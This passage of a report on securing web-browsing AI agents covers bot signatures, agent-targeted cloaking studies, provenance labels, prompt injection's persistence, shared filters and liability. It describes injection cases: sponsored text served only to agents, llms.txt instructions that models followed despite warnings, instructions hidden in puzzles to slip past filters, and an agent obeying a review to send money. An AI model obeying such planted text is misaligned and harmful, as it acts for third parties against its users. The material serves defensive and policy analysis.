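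A valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that its user authorised the visit. It also doesn't authenticate the page that the site sends back, so it protects agents less than it protects websites, which can use it to detect impostors.

#### How websites treat agents now

In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how websites' responses depend on the name a visiting program gives. They requested pages from 4,705 popular sites, changing only the name and keeping the software and network the same, and compared the results with those for an ordinary Chrome browser.

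| Name given in the request | Sites that refused | Sites that sent an altered page |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firefox browser | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User (Anthropic's page reader) | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI's page reader) | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| GPTBot (collects OpenAI's training data) | 26.2% | 4.3% |

Many of these refusals seem aimed at impostors. The researchers asked Anthropic's real page reader to fetch 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation, and it received 77%. The sites blocked only 2%, and most of the other failures occurred because Anthropic's own software declined to fetch the page.

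Agents that can't prove their identity therefore have an incentive to lie about it. When the researchers' imitation agents claimed to be Chrome instead, 61% of the refusals disappeared. Signatures would let a small company's agent prove its identity without the company owning a block of internet addresses.

*Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) records the concern that sites might come to expect signatures from every bot, which would raise the barrier for new bots and favour large companies. The protocol gives sites no grounds to distrust unsigned requests, but it can't stop sites from distrusting them.

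#### Different pages for different readers

A site that can recognise an agent can also send it a different page. Meunier and Major list this among the protocol's uses. Nottingham explains that some people defend this practice as a site's right to choose what it shows each audience, for example by hiding prices from competitors' bots, while others object to the lack of transparency. Franklin and colleagues warn that requiring agents to disclose their identity would help attackers serve them tailored traps.

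Chen and colleagues have found little of this so far. Most of the altered pages were simplified or rearranged, and the unknown bot often received these versions too. On four sites, text addressed to AI systems appeared only in the agent's copy. Three offered technical documentation or a note for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent agents a bank's sponsored text that neither people nor Google's search crawler received.

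Attackers can already recognise agents that give their real names, so signatures probably add only modestly to this danger, but they could make it harder to detect. Chen and colleagues could imitate ChatGPT's name but not its signature. If a site served a hostile page only to visitors with a valid OpenAI signature, outside researchers could not see it without OpenAI's help.

Agent companies could detect text shown only to agents by fetching the page a second time as an ordinary browser and comparing the two copies. A simple comparison wrongly flags 7.2% of sites because advertisements and headlines change between visits. The researchers cut this to 0.9% by first measuring how much each page varies, and still detected 97% of the changes they had planted on test pages. But the check requires extra requests, and it makes the agent pose as a browser, which Web Bot Auth is meant to make unnecessary.

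### Labels that show where content came from

A provenance label is a signed record attached to content. In Content Credentials, the best-known system, software computes a short code from a picture or other file and signs it with details such as who published the file and how they edited it. If someone later changes the file, the code no longer matches. Publishers and the makers of cameras and editing software have to add the labels, and browsers or agents have to check them.

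A valid label proves who signed the content and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. Thomas Germain could have signed his false article about the hot-dog championship, and the label would have correctly named him as its publisher.

Labels are more useful against impersonation. An agent with a record of which key belonged to the cryptocurrency service DeBank could have rejected the imitation site's claim to be official. A missing label is weak evidence of deception, because most honest content has none and many websites strip labels from uploaded files.

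Franklin and colleagues propose a standard way for websites to declare which content they intend for AI systems, and a requirement that agents cite sources users can check. Checking a citation works only if the site shows the user the same page it showed the agent.

Site owners can also use declared content to steer agents. Chen and colleagues found an llms.txt file, which owners write for language models, on 17% of 6,648 popular domains. On about 70 sites, the file included instructions on how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over outside sources, or which of its products to recommend. All six models they tested were more likely to act as instructed when the file contained such instructions, and a warning that the content was untrusted did not remove the effect. A search for hostile commands may miss these milder instructions, which could be why Andrews found almost no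 injection attempts in such files.

### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, so he wants developers to focus on limiting the harm it can do. He advises them to restrict the model's actions with fixed rules outside the model, log what it reads and does, and distrust any product that claims to "stop" injection. If a system's owner can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. His advice follows TS 104 223, a set of basic security requirements for AI from the European standards body ETSI.

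He also explains why waiting would be risky. Attacks on databases through web forms peaked around 2010, after databases had become central to many websites, and safer methods became standard only after a decade of breaches. Developers are now adding language models to most kinds of software with a similarly poor understanding of injection.

Gavish (2026) takes much the same view in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writing that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Anthropic's browser results for Opus 5 are encouraging but don't refute either of them, because attackers will keep trying new methods.

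In the United States, NIST is less pessimistic than David C's article. It describes many current agents as vulnerable to hijacking and presents the task as measuring the risk in order to reduce it. In January 2026 it asked the public for advice on securing agents, in a notice that listed indirect prompt injection among the new risks (Federal Register, 2026). *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review by Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) for the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, reports that NIST received more than 80 substantive replies in March.

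Web Bot Auth is further along as a technical standard but still unfinished. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules, published Meunier and Major's draft in September 2026. The draft expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it.

### When everyone relies on the same filter

A filter that many companies share can be better than any they would build alone, and a correction to it protects all their users at once. But an attack that gets past the filter at one company will also get past it at all of them.

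Suppose ten companies each use a filter that misses 10% of hostile texts, and their misses are independent. A hostile text chosen at random would get past an average of one company's filter. If all ten companies shared a better filter that missed only 5%, the average would fall to 0.5.

But if an attacker can test 100 texts in advance, at least one will almost certainly (99.4%) pass the shared filter and reach all ten companies' agents. With separate filters, the best of the 100 would typically reach four companies. Real filters probably overlap more than this example assumes, because companies build them from similar models, so separate filters would offer less protection.

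The filter's weaknesses may also be easy to predict. *Beyond guardrails*, a post by the software company Red Hat, points out that a small, fast filtering model can miss an instruction hidden in a puzzle that the larger model behind it can solve. A filter as capable as the main model avoids this but makes every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat recommends treating filters as a safety net for known attacks and still protecting the application itself.

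Even without an attacker, one mistaken change to a default rule at Cloudflare or Akamai could affect agents on thousands of sites. The two companies deliver pages and block unwanted traffic for 49% of the sites that Chen and colleagues measured, and those sites account for 75% of the refusals. In their tests, an agent that received a refusal notice instead of the page nearly always gave its user a materially different answer.

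Web Bot Auth has a similar weak point, since every site that checks an agent's signature gets the key from the operator's server. An outage there could make the agent unrecognisable everywhere at once, so Meunier and Major tell sites to keep using a stored copy of the key if the server goes down. Storing copies also slows the response to a theft, because a stolen key cannot be revoked immediately and a site may accept it until it next refreshes its copy.

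### Who is liable

Suppose an attacker posts an instruction in a shop's review section, and a visitor's agent obeys it and sends the attacker $500. The attacker is plainly responsible but may be impossible to find. Franklin and colleagues use the term "accountability gap" for the open legal question of how to divide the loss among the agent's operator, the company that supplied the model and the owner of the website.

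The website owner may have a strong defence. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects sites from liability for what their users post. In the European Union, a site can lose its protection if it knows about illegal content and doesn't remove it promptly. The customer's claim against a bank may depend on whether the customer authorised the payment. That is harder to decide when the customer had given the agent general permission to make payments.

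Franklin and colleagues want the law to distinguish between content that an agent merely misunderstands and a deliberate trap. An instruction to send money is easy to classify. The page Google found, which was built to hold AI readers in an endless download, is harder to classify because its owner may only have wanted to keep scrapers away.

Who pays for such losses also affects which defences get built. Making website owners pay would give job boards and marketplaces more reason to filter what their users post, but it wouldn't make a criminal's own site any safer. If the agent's operator had to pay, it would have a reason to restrict what the agent can do on every site, including hostile ones. That seems the better default for payments, since the operator decides whether the agent can spend money without asking.

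Any such rule works only if the operator keeps the text that the agent read. Otherwise, after the attacker deletes the review, the customer may be unable to show that it contained a planted instruction.
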